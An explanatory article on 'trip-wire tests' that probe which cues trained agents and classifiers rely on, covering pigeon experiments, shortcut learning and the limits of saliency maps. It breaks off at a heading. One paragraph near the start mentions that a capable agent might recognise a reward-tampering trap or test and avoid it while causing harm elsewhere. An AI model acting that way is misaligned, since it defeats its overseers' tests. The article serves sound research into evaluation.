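# Trip-wire tests: finding out what a trained agent is really responding to

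## What a trip-wire test is, how it is built and how it is scored

A trip-wire test is an experiment to find out which features of its surroundings a trained agent responds to. The tester plants a stimulus that should, or should not, set off a certain behaviour, and records whether the behaviour occurs. Researchers have run such tests on programs that play video games, on robots and on language models. Most of them use the terms "interventions" or "counterfactual evaluations"; "trip-wire test" is a descriptive name, not an established term.

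An agent is a trained system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In most work on this subject, the policy is learned through reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward when they go well, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase that reward. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the reward still to come. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, in *Beyond Value*, tested a strategy-game agent whose value function takes a summary of the battlefield and returns a probability of winning. They point out that developers usually grade agents by their average reward over a set of test scenarios, which gives limited evidence about what an agent will do outside that set. Trip-wire tests are one way to get better evidence.

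"Trip wire" has two other uses in the same literature. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposes guarding against an agent that tampers with its own reward by deliberately leaving in a plausible vulnerability that the agent could exploit but should not, and monitoring it so that the developers can stop the agent at once if it does. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it while doing less obvious harm elsewhere. This warning applies equally to any test that an agent can recognise as a test. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) uses the phrase for spots on the screen of an Atari game that the agent watches so that it can act when a ball or a bullet crosses them.

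### Reynolds's pigeons

The logic of the test is older than machine learning. In 1961 the psychologist George S. Reynolds published "Attention in the pigeon", which reported an experiment with two birds. *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años* (Vila and Monroy, 2015) describes the experiment in detail. Reynolds trained the birds to peck at a key with an image projected on it. Pecking sometimes brought food when the key showed a white triangle on a red background, but never when it showed a white circle on a green background. The two displays alternated every three minutes. After six sessions Reynolds stopped the food and showed each part separately: the triangle and the circle on black, and the red and green backgrounds without a figure.

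One bird pecked mostly at the triangle. The other pecked mostly at the red. Neither pecked much at the circle or the green.

Both birds had learned the task. A red background always came with a triangle, so the food schedule rewarded attention to either shape or colour equally. The difference between the birds appeared only when Reynolds showed them the shapes and colours separately.

Reynolds therefore defined an organism as attending to a stimulus when that stimulus controls its responding. Under this definition, attention cannot conflict with behaviour, because behaviour is the only evidence of it. In some artificial networks, researchers can also read internal values called attention, which can be inconsistent with what the agent does.

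Vila and Monroy found only three direct replications of Reynolds's experiment, all with results at odds with the original. Wilkie and Masson (1976), in *Attention in the pigeon*, trained birds on the same two compounds and tested the four parts without food, as Reynolds had. They then compared how fast the birds learned to discriminate with each part on its own. According to Vila and Monroy, both parts of the compound could control pecking, including the part that a bird had seemed to ignore. So a bird that does not peck at a triangle may still have learned something about triangles. Likewise, if a stimulus fails to trigger a behaviour in an agent under one set of conditions, the agent may still respond to it under others.

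### Why the reward is the same for two features that always occur together

For Reynolds's purposes, shape and colour were equally good guides, but the designer of an agent usually wants it to respond to one particular feature. In an invented example, an agent stands in front of a door with a lamp beside it. It should open the door when the lamp is green and leave it shut when the lamp is red. In training, the green lamp always hung to the left of the door and the red lamp to the right.

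The door's colour determines whether opening it is correct. Its position only correlated with colour in training, so position is a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with success in training but does not cause it. A policy that succeeds in training by relying on a spurious feature is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. It notes that related problems are known in comparative psychology, and suggests that shortcut learning may be common to learning systems in general, including animals.

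A little counting shows why the training reward is no help here. The lamp can be green or red and can hang on the left or the right, so there are four situations. A policy that always does the same thing in the same situation must pick "open" or "leave shut" for each of the four, which gives sixteen possible policies. Four of these earn full reward in training:

- open if the lamp is green
- open if the lamp is on the left
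- open only if it is both green and on the left
- open if it is either green or on the left

If the two training situations come up equally often, the average reward is

average reward = ½ × (reward in green-left) + ½ × (reward in red-right)

and the formula has no term for a green lamp on the right or a red lamp on the left. The four policies differ only in those two missing situations. More training of the same kind cannot help, and neither can a more exact measurement of the reward. Which policy the agent ends up with depends on other things, such as which feature is easier to extract from the image and which random numbers the network started from.

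Formal definitions of a spurious feature do not all cover this case. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides an input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part adds information about the right answer, beyond what the core part gives, during training but not during deployment. This definition fits a feature that helps a predictor because the core feature is incomplete. It does not cover the lamp, because anyone who knows the colour learns nothing more from the position, in training or afterwards. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, raises a related objection to a different definition, arguing that a spurious correlation can be perfect, with a coefficient of one, and that its strength should not decide whether it counts as spurious. Defining a spurious feature by whether it brings about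 success covers both perfect and imperfect correlations.

A shortcut can also stay hidden after the two features stop occurring together, if the reward depends only on the final result. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could search the web or run Python code. During training they put an irrelevant tag, resembling a marker from a web index, in front of every factual question, for which a search is useful. Then they put the tag in front of school-level maths problems, for which a search is not useful. The trained agent searched the web on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. The agent could run a pointless search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so someone who graded only the answers would probably have thought nothing of the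 1.4-point gap.

### Building the test

The tester guesses which feature the agent relies on, then changes that feature and as little else as possible. The tester can do this in four ways: by inserting a stimulus, removing one, moving one, or putting two cues in conflict.

Yang and colleagues used insertion with their tag. Insertion works best when the agent gets the same question with and without the stimulus, because the question's difficulty then doesn't affect the comparison.

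A removal test takes the cue away and measures how much of the behaviour remains. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, used removal in a modern experiment similar to Reynolds's. Six pigeons learned to sort patterns of five coloured discs into two categories. One disc always indicated the correct category, and the other four were less reliable. When the researchers replaced the reliable disc with an empty circle, average accuracy fell from 93.4% to 58.3%, where chance was 50%. A drawback of removal is that the gap is itself something new, which may also affect behaviour. One bird was already aiming most of its pecks at the reliable disc, but its choices in the first test session suggested that its attention was much more scattered. The researchers suspect that the unfamiliar patterns had distracted it.

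Moving a stimulus avoids the gap, because everything the agent saw in training is still in the scene. It is the obvious choice when the tester suspects that the agent has learned to respond to an object's location instead of the object itself, for example when a lamp always hung on the left during training.

In a conflict test, two cues that agreed throughout training point to different actions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze and then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Most chose the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. A conflict test ranks the cues but does not show that the losing cue has no influence.

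A trip-wire test also ranks only the cues that the tester thought to separate, and the tester may have described those cues wrongly. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, as if they were now following shape. The researchers suggest that this happened because of how a computer stores colour. A yellow pixel has high values in both the red and green channels, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. Agents that used the green channel went for the green line, and agents that used the red channel went for the yellow gem, which in their input was as red as the original target. On this account, most of the agents had not quite learned either "colour" or "shape" in the ordinary sense of the words.

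Whatever the manipulation, each planted stimulus is either a target, which should trigger the behaviour, or a lure, which should not but will if the agent relies on the wrong feature. In the lamp example, green on the right is a target and red on the left is a lure. A test needs both, because an agent that opens every door would pass a test made only of targets, and an agent that never moves would pass one made only of lures.

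The test also needs a control condition, a comparison run with a change of similar size that should make no difference. The tester of the door agent might move a clock from one side of the door to the other. If that disrupts the agent's behavior as much as moving the lamp does, the agent is sensitive to any change in the scene, and the lamp result is weak evidence that it relies on the lamp in particular.

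The right control depends on the claim. To measure how often an agent would touch an object by accident, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible one in the maze. Agents on their way to the yellow line stepped on it about 20% of the time, so an agent that reaches one object first in 80% of trials may have as strong a preference as the test can register. They also recorded how long the agents took, so that they would not mistake a loss of skill for a change of goal. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average, and one that moved at random took 96. Yang and colleagues needed to check whether any language model would react to a tag that mentions the web. When they showed the tag to the model before training, it searched on 0.1% of the maths problems. A model trained on the same questions without the tag searched on 1.5%. Both rates are far below the 40.1%, which therefore has to come from the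 pairing of tag and question in training.

Lam and colleagues used a control as the test itself. Their strategy game has a top lane and a bottom lane with identical rules, so swapping the lanes in the input should also swap the agent's predictions, but some predictions did not swap. The tester only needs to know which changes should leave the agent's reasoning unchanged, and doesn't have to suspect a particular spurious feature beforehand.

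The agent must also not learn from the test itself. Reynolds gave no food during his tests, and Castro and colleagues gave food for any choice on test trials, so neither procedure showed the birds which answer was right. With an artificial agent, the tester can stop all learning before the test starts.

### Scoring the lamp example

Suppose the tester runs 100 trials in each of the four situations and counts how often the agent opens the door. The door example and its figures are invented.

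| | Lamp on the left | Lamp on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Green lamp (should open) | 97 | 12 |
| Red lamp (should leave shut) | 91 | 2 |

A response to a target is a hit, and a response to a lure is a false alarm. In the two situations that occurred in training, the agent opens for 97% of green lamps and 2% of red ones, so it looks nearly perfect. In the two new situations, its hit rate is 12% and its false alarm rate is 91%.

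The effect of colour is the change in openings when the colour changes and the position stays fixed. Green instead of red adds 97 − 91 = 6 openings on the left and 12 − 2 = 10 on the right, an average of 8. The effect of position is calculated the same way. Left instead of right adds 97 − 12 = 85 openings for a green lamp and 91 − 2 = 89 for a red one, an average of 87. The agent opens the door for lamps on the left and responds only slightly to their colour.

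The training situations alone give only one difference, 97 − 2 = 95 points. This is the sum of the two effects, 8 and 87, but the separate effects can't be worked out from the total. An effect of 95 points for colour and 0 for position would give the same difference.

With 100 trials in each situation, each of the two effects has a margin of error of about 5 points either way (at 95% confidence). The influence of colour is therefore probably real, somewhere between 3 and 13 points, and the influence of position is much larger. The averages are a fair summary here because the two figures behind each are close together (6 and 10 points for colour, 85 and 89 for position). The tester should still report all four cells, because an average would hide a case where colour mattered a great deal on the left and not at all on the right.

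Yang and colleagues use the simplest version of the same score. They subtract the rate of the behaviour without the cue from the rate with it, on identical questions that do not call for the behaviour. For the tag in front of the maths problems, the score is 40.1 − 0.9, or 39.2 points.

### How many trials, and how many agents

A clean result from a short test is weaker than it looks. Say that the agent meets a lure 30 times and never responds. If its true rate of false alarms is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean sheet is

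p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent never falls for the lure in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on how often it would is 9.5%, or almost one time in ten. With 300 clean trials, the limit drops to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials comes close enough for most purposes, so a tester who wants to rule out a rate of one in a thousand needs about 3,000 clean trials.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but trials of software can be far from independent. If an agent without any randomness is started thirty times from the same position in the same scene, it does the same thing every time, so the thirty runs count as one trial. To get more trials, the tester has to vary the layout, the starting point or the background.

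More trials on one agent also don't show what another agent from the same training procedure relies on. Training starts from random numbers, and a different random seed can change which feature the agent relies on without changing its score on the task. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents to study this. Among 100 that differed only in their seed, most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and were just as competent in the maze. In a larger batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was both highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Each agent went through 1,000 mazes for every pair of objects, and testing the other 511 in more mazes would not have revealed that one.

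The same arithmetic applies to agents as to trials. If ten separately trained agents all resist a lure, up to 26% of training runs could still produce an agent that does not. A company that only wants to know about the model it is about to release can test that model alone. But a claim that a training method produces or avoids shortcuts needs tests of many agents, because a single agent is a sample of one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek add that an explanation of one model's behaviour may stop being true if its makers retrain it with a different seed.

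Averaging over agents can also hide differences between them. All six of Castro and colleagues' pigeons reached 90% accuracy, the fastest in 5 days and the slowest in 36. The researchers fitted a model to each bird's test choices and summarized its attention on a scale from 0 (everything on one disc) to 1 (spread evenly over all five). The birds' scores ranged from 0 to 0.87. When the reliable disc and the others indicated different categories, the group followed the reliable disc on 76.4% of trials, but individual birds differed greatly.

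### Attention weights, saliency maps and behaviour

The tests described so far show whether a stimulus changes what the agent does, but not how it does so inside the network or why a stimulus has no effect. Researchers study these questions with attention data, which come in two forms with different strengths.

Attention weights are numbers that some networks compute as part of their own operation, and that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. In the Atari agent of Mott and colleagues, the first layers turn the screen image into a grid of locations. Each location has a "key", which the network uses for matching, and a "value", which holds the content to pass on. (This "value" has nothing to do with the value function.) The part of the network that chooses actions sends out a "query". The network compares the query with the key at every location and converts the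 results into weights that are positive and add up to one. It then multiplies the content at each location by its weight and adds everything together:

answer = sum over all locations of (weight × content)

The action-choosing part gets information about the image only through four such answers at each step, and a location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to them. The weights are good evidence because they are part of the machinery that produces the action, but they don't show exactly which pixels mattered. The layers that build the grid mix in information from neighbouring locations and earlier frames, so the content at one spot may describe something that is, or was, next to it. Mott and colleagues write that the maps do not necessarily fully explain the agent's decisions.

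A saliency map comes from outside the agent's own decision process. In a common method, the researcher blurs or covers a small patch of the image, runs the network again, and records how far the output moves:

saliency of a patch = size of the difference between the policy's output with and without the change

The researcher repeats this for every patch and colours the image by the results. The resulting map is a series of small removal tests on patches that need not correspond to any object. The method needs no attention mechanism, so it works on almost any network. However, a blurred patch may be unlike anything in training, so the output may change because the image is odd rather than because the patch matters. Mott and colleagues also object that such maps cannot reveal when a decision depends on something being absent from the frame.

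When an agent fails a trip-wire test, the tester can compare the attention data with the agent's behaviour. Each of the four possible combinations suggests a hypothesis, which needs a further test before anyone should believe it.

| Did the agent attend to the stimulus? | Did the behaviour follow? | Hypothesis | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent acts on the stimulus. If the stimulus is a lure, the agent relies on the wrong feature. | Plant a control object of the same size. If it draws the same attention and the same action, novelty may explain both. |
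| Yes | No | The stimulus reaches the network but does not drive this action. | Vary the stimulus and watch the other outputs, including the value function. |
| No | Yes | The information takes another route, such as memory or a neighbouring location, or the behaviour was about to occur anyway. | Run the same trial again without the stimulus. |
| No | No | The agent did not detect the stimulus, or has learned to ignore it. | Plant a larger or more familiar version. |

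An agent that attends to something without acting on it is not necessarily faulty. Mott and colleagues often found high attention weights on the displayed score, which they attributed to the value function, since the score is an important input to it.

The reverse case, behaviour without attention, appeared among Castro and colleagues' pigeons. They measured a bird's attention by where it pecked. After two days of training, one bird, 30Y, aimed only 23% of its pecks at the reliable disc, yet in the next day's test it chose correctly every time that disc appeared alone. This alone is weak evidence, because there were only four such trials and a bird that guessed would get all four right one time in sixteen. But over the twelve sessions of the final test, the bird chose correctly on 83% of the trials with that disc alone. It could evidently use a disc it had seldom pecked, so where a pigeon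 pecks is an imperfect measure of what it takes in.

When an agent neither attends to a stimulus nor acts on it, the result is most likely to mislead if the stimulus is a lure, because the agent appears to pass even though it may never have registered the lure. Ramanauskas and Şimşek took the maze with the yellow line from earlier work. The original version shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, and they found that this erased the lines about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent that goes to the gem because it can see the gem but not the red line gives the same result as an agent that prefers gems. Before comparing the agents' preferences, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects so that they stayed visible.

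## Hint pixels planted in Atari games

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2018), Greydanus, Koul and colleagues planted a cue in three Atari games to test whether saliency maps could expose an agent that plays well for the wrong reason. The maps did, but the researchers already knew where on the screen to look. Later experiments with planted features found that saliency maps do much worse when people don't know what to look for, and sometimes even when they do.

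### How perturbation saliency works

The agents played Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. Each received the current frame, reduced to 80 × 80 grey pixels, and kept a memory of earlier frames. Its network output a value function and a score for every possible action, and converted the scores into probabilities.

The researchers made their saliency maps by blurring one small region at a time and rerunning the network. They blurred only the current frame and left the earlier ones alone. The blur mixes the frame with a smeared copy of itself:

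blurred frame = original frame × (1 − M) + smeared copy × M

The mask M is largest at the chosen spot and fades towards zero with distance. In Pong, blurring the ball spreads out its pixels, so the network gets less exact information about where the ball is. A grey square would hide the ball too, but its own edges and colour could also change the network's output.

The saliency of the spot (i, j) at time t is half the squared change in the action scores, summed over all actions:

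S_policy(t, i, j) = ½ × Σ (score without the blur − score with the blur)²

The formula for the value function has the same form:

S_value(t, i, j) = ½ × (value without the blur − value with the blur)²

Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 256 blurs per frame. They laid the two resulting maps over the game, usually in blue for the policy and red for the value function.

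A spot can be bright on the saliency map without affecting the agent's action. Suppose an agent gives the actions "up", "stay" and "down" the scores 2, 1 and 0, and a blur over the ball changes these to 1, 2 and 0. The saliency of that spot is ½ × (1 + 1 + 0) = 1, and the agent now prefers to stay. Suppose a blur somewhere else raises all three scores by one, to 3, 2 and 1. The saliency there is higher, ½ × (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, but the agent chooses exactly as before, because the probabilities of its actions depend only on the differences between the scores. Greydanus and colleagues used the scores because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities.

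### The planted hints

For every frame, the researchers looked up the action that a strong "expert" agent gave the highest probability. They displayed it as a hint at the top of the screen, a pattern of pixels with one position for each action and the expert's choice lit up. Then they trained new agents to copy the expert's choices, without using rewards. An agent could learn to do this by working out what to do from the ball, the paddle and the rest of the game, or by reading the hint.

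Greydanus and colleagues called these agents "overfit". They also trained control agents the same way, but filled the hint pixels with random values so these agents had to use the game itself. They stopped training after three million frames, when all the agents scored at least as well as human baselines. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play.

In all three games, the overfit agents' saliency maps highlighted the hint pixels, and the control agents' maps did not show the same focus. This comparison is convincing because the control agents also had a changing pattern of pixels at the top of the screen. If the method simply highlighted anything bright or changeable, both kinds of agent would have produced similar maps.

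In some frames, however, the maps highlighted both the hints and the ball, so they did not show that the overfit agents used only the hints.

### The survey of 31 students

Greydanus and colleagues then asked whether non-experts could use the maps. They showed 31 students at Oregon State University videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each pair of videos, the students said which agent had the more robust strategy.

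| | Can't tell | Overfit agent | Control agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 16.1% | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| Video with saliency | 16.1% | 25.8% | 58.1% |

The control agent went from 11 votes to 18 and the overfit agent from 15 to 8, a net change of seven students. If exactly seven students switched, all in the same direction, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 64, but the published totals don't show how many moved each way. All the students also saw the maps second, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice.

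The students' answers to another question are stronger evidence that they understood the maps. They were asked what the overfit agent mainly used to make its decisions. After seeing only the plain video, 67.7% chose the ball, and with the saliency maps the same share chose the hint pixels. For the control agent, the share choosing the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3% with the maps. The researchers attributed this drop to the maps showing that the agent also tracked the paddle and the bricks.

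The survey measures whether people can read a saliency map, not whether the map is accurate. The researchers counted "the control agent is more robust" as the correct answer only because they expected it to be true.

### The missing lure test

Greydanus and colleagues reported no runs in which they removed or scrambled the hints after training. They could have run a simple lure test by lighting up the hint for an action the expert would not have taken. The agent's false alarm rate would be the share of frames in which it followed the false hint. Running the same test on the control agents would show how often an agent takes the hinted action by coincidence.

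This would have shown that the hints change what the agent does, whereas the saliency maps only show that the hints change its scores. It would also have measured how much the agent had learned about the game despite the hints, which matters because some maps also highlighted the ball. Finally, it would have provided a tested answer to the survey question about robustness.

A false hint would also be more familiar to the overfit agents than a blurred one. They had never seen a blurred hint, so its novelty may explain some of the change in their scores. They had seen the hint for the wrong action many times, but with a different picture below it.

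The tester would need to show the agent false hints both on frames from recorded games and in live play. The recorded frames would measure how much the agent relies on the hint itself, and live play would measure how much that reliance hurts the agent's play. Live play alone can't isolate reliance on the hint, because an agent that follows a few false hints soon ends up in situations it never met in training and may play badly for that reason.

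### When nobody knows what to look for

Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that the planted hints are the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a saliency map. Greydanus and colleagues based their other findings on watching the maps. In Pong, for example, when a strong agent lined up a winning shot, its map covered little besides its own paddle and left out the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that works against one predictable opponent. They may be right, but they did not report testing the agent against another opponent. When other researchers tested saliency-based explanations of Atari agents, several failed.

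Maps can still be a good source of guesses. The maps for several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led Greydanus and colleagues to examine the reward, and they found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. They could check this part of the explanation without relying on the maps.

People usually make saliency maps to find problems that nobody planted. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the image.

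They planted three kinds of signal in training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal always pointed to one category. In X-rays of hands, for example, the tag appeared on the images of children before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they took images that lacked it and that the model did not put in the linked category. Then they added the signal and ran the model again:

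spurious score = share of these images that the model now puts in the linked category

Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its spurious score was above 0.85, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every category. The score is a trip-wire test by insertion, so they had behavioural evidence of what each model relied on before they looked at any map. Greydanus and colleagues did not have this evidence for their agents.

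Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps from four saliency methods with an ideal map that highlights only the planted signal. All four use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each pixel, so the results do not apply directly to the blurring method. On a similarity index where 1 means identical, the maps of spurious hand X-ray models scored between 0.65 and 0.81 when the image contained the tag, and between 0.13 and 0.21 when the signal was a blurred background. Researchers could therefore use the methods to confirm a visible signal they already suspected, but not a subtle one.

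They also raised false alarms. When the image contained a tag, the maps for normal hand X-ray models scored between 0.46 and 0.61, even though these models ignored it. In a task on dog breeds, maps from the simplest gradient method matched the ideal slightly better for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). Someone who saw only those maps could not have told which model used the tag.

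The imagined engineer has a harder problem, because the images at hand may not contain the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal models on such images and concluded that the maps did not reveal the tag, but their figures are less clear. For hand X-rays, one method gave quite similar maps for both models (0.75), while the other three scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb, so the maps often did differ. The engineer could not use this difference, however, without a normal model for comparison.

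### Two hundred people judge a model

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw maps from SmoothGrad, a gradient-based saliency method. Others saw scores from TCAV, which measures how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user chooses, or a ranking of the training images that had most influenced the model. A comparison group saw only the model's predictions. These are the median ratings:

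| | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the spurious model. With a warning, only the people who saw concept scores did. The saliency maps helped somewhat, since people who saw them rated the spurious model one point below the normal one. But their median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a reviewer who feels neutral about a defective model will probably not stop its release.

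This fits with the survey of students by Greydanus and colleagues. The students had an easier job because they compared an overfit agent with a control agent, and the hints were a separate group of pixels at the top of the screen.

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who uses a saliency map for this purpose to start from a suspected signal. The user should make maps for images that contain the signal, and for the category it would point to. A user with a suspected signal and suitable images could also calculate the spurious score, which answers the question more directly.

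### Making sure that a network uses the planted feature

Planting a feature does not guarantee that a network will use it. Greydanus and colleagues left the whole game on the screen, so their overfit agents could have learned from the ball as well as from the hints. If a saliency map then highlights the ball, nobody can tell whether the map is wrong or the agent was in fact using the ball.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by making the other features useless. They took photographs of two species of bird and kept each label with probability r, and otherwise swapped it for the other one. They then planted a feature, such as a watermark, that matched the new labels. A network that ignores the planted feature can expect to be right at most this often:

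highest accuracy without the planted feature = the larger of r and 1 − r

At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so a network that uses only the bird can't beat 50% accuracy on average. A network that reaches 95% on new images must be relying almost entirely on the planted feature.

An ideal saliency map would put nearly all of its weight in the region the researchers changed. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks with five kinds of change: a watermark, blurring, pixel noise, and shifts in brightness or hue. Seventy passed 95% accuracy. SHAP, the best of five saliency methods, put an average of 69% of its weight in the changed region. That region covered an average of 40% of the image, so a random map would have put about 40% of its weight there. The methods often did better when a watermark was present than when it was absent, although its absence was just as informative about the label.

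They tested attention weights in the same way, on beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in reviews with one label and to "a" in reviews with the other. The network got over 97% of the labels right, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received just 8.6% of the attention, so somebody who read the attention weights as a list of important words would have missed them. This network first passes the words through a layer that combines each one with its context, so the weight on a nearby noun may carry information about its article.

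Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers do a "dry run" before using a tool on the model they care about. The developers train another model that is certain to rely on a known feature, then check that the tool finds it. For an Atari agent, this could mean training a network to copy random actions that only the hint pixels reveal. If the network copied them accurately, that would prove it relies on the hint pixels, so the developers would know what the correct saliency map looks like. A tool that passes this check can still fail on a subtler feature, so the planted feature should resemble the kind of problem the developers fear.

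### Planted features in newer work

A feature that stands out can also make a tool look better than it is. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using pictures, some of which had a translucent watermark. For one set of networks, the watermark was on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. For another, it was on half of each, so it was useless as a clue. The last set was trained on pictures without the watermark.

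The first set learned the shortcut, as their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs, on a standard measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But all five saliency methods highlighted the watermark in all three sets, giving its area about twice the average importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue explained at most 3% of the variation in that importance. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter that uses no information about the network.

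This is the false alarm problem again. The control agents of Greydanus and colleagues resemble the networks for which the watermark was useless, yet the maps did separate their two kinds of agent. One possible reason is that blurring a region and rerunning the network records a real change in its output. The hints may also have been a stronger cue, because they showed the expert's favourite action in every frame, while the watermark was wrong for a fifth of the pictures. Telling these reasons apart would require running both kinds of method on the same agents.

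Saliency maps can also miss a shortcut when its cue is absent from the image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) put a red square on the training images of sheep but not on those of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. On one such mistake, a popular saliency method highlighted mainly the sheep, because there was no square to highlight. Bacha and George found the cause by tracing the decision back to the most influential training images and mapping which parts of those images mattered. The hint pixels didn't pose this problem, because they were on the screen in every frame.

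Some newer methods search for shortcuts without being told which ones to look for. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers* (2026) describes a test with five planted sounds. The networks learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of these, described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. This is a better result than Adebayo and colleagues found for images, though on a small number of cases. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) generates altered images to see which changes affect a classifier. It reports finding spurious features that an older method, which looks for patterns across many saliency maps, failed to identify reliably.

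Planting a feature at several strengths is a stricter check. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies the share of images with a shortcut from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. As a network relies more on the shortcut, a good tool should give less weight to the real features. None of three versions of an established method did so reliably across datasets. The paper's own method did, but its developers have an interest in that result, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

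Researchers still use perturbation saliency on game-playing agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to double-check results from other saliency methods. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to check saliency maps without planting anything. The tester starts with a ruined image, restores the pixels in order of saliency, and sees how soon the agent returns to its original choice. If a few pixels are enough, the map probably highlights the ones that matter for that choice.

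Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can flow through. It reproduces the original emulator's memory and screen exactly on 64 games. Because they know how every part of the console works, they can compare a gradient map with the true path from the joystick to a pixel on the screen. So far they have shown that such comparisons are possible, but they have not ranked any methods. Knowing how the console works also doesn't show how an agent playing on it works, so finding out whether an agent reads a hint still requires testing the agent.

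## An enemy inserted into Seaquest

Mott and colleagues changed the picture in front of a trained agent and watched what it did, which is the kind of test missing from the hint-pixel study. They used Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine and shoots fish and other enemies. The enemies arrive in a very regular pattern, so an agent might score well by learning when and where to fire, without responding to the fish. The researchers therefore added a fish at a time and place where none had appeared in training. The agent moved towards it and fired.

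### From the image to the action

This agent's policy gets information about the image only through its attention weights. The agent's first layers turn a colour image of 210 × 160 pixels into a grid of 27 × 20 locations and describe each location with 128 numbers. Eight of these numbers form the key, and the other 120 form the value, or content. The network then adds 64 fixed numbers to the end of every key and every value to encode the location's position on the screen.

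The part of the network that chooses actions has a memory. From the state of this memory before the current image arrives, the network computes four queries, each a list of 72 numbers, the same length as an extended key. It compares a query with the key at each location (i, j) by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results:

match(i, j) = Σ query(l) × key(i, j, l), summed over the 72 numbers l

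A spatial softmax then converts the matches into attention weights:

weight(i, j) = exp(match(i, j)) ÷ Σ exp(match), summed over all locations

The softmax exaggerates differences between the matches. If there were only three locations, with matches of 4, 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Finally, the network forms the answer by adding up the weighted content, separately for each of the 184 numbers in an extended value.

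The grid's content consists of 64,800 numbers, and the four answers together contain 736. The part that chooses actions receives only these answers, the queries, its previous action and the previous reward.

The network attaches the position numbers because adding everything up would otherwise lose the information about where things are. The position numbers also allow two kinds of query. A "what" query matches on content, so it can find a fish anywhere, and the position numbers in the answer show where the fish is. A "where" query matches on position and returns whatever is there. A single query can combine the two.

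Because the weights are part of this calculation, an attention map can differ from a saliency map made by blurring. Suppose an agent attends to an empty black patch of the screen where a bullet might enter. Blurring the patch has no effect, because blurred black is still black, so the saliency map doesn't highlight it, but the attention map does.

Mott and colleagues also made blur-based maps of their agent playing Ms. Pac-Man, and these agreed well with its attention. The map for the policy highlighted the area around Pac-Man, matching the attention map of one query, and the map for the value function followed the paths further ahead, matching that of another.

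### The fish

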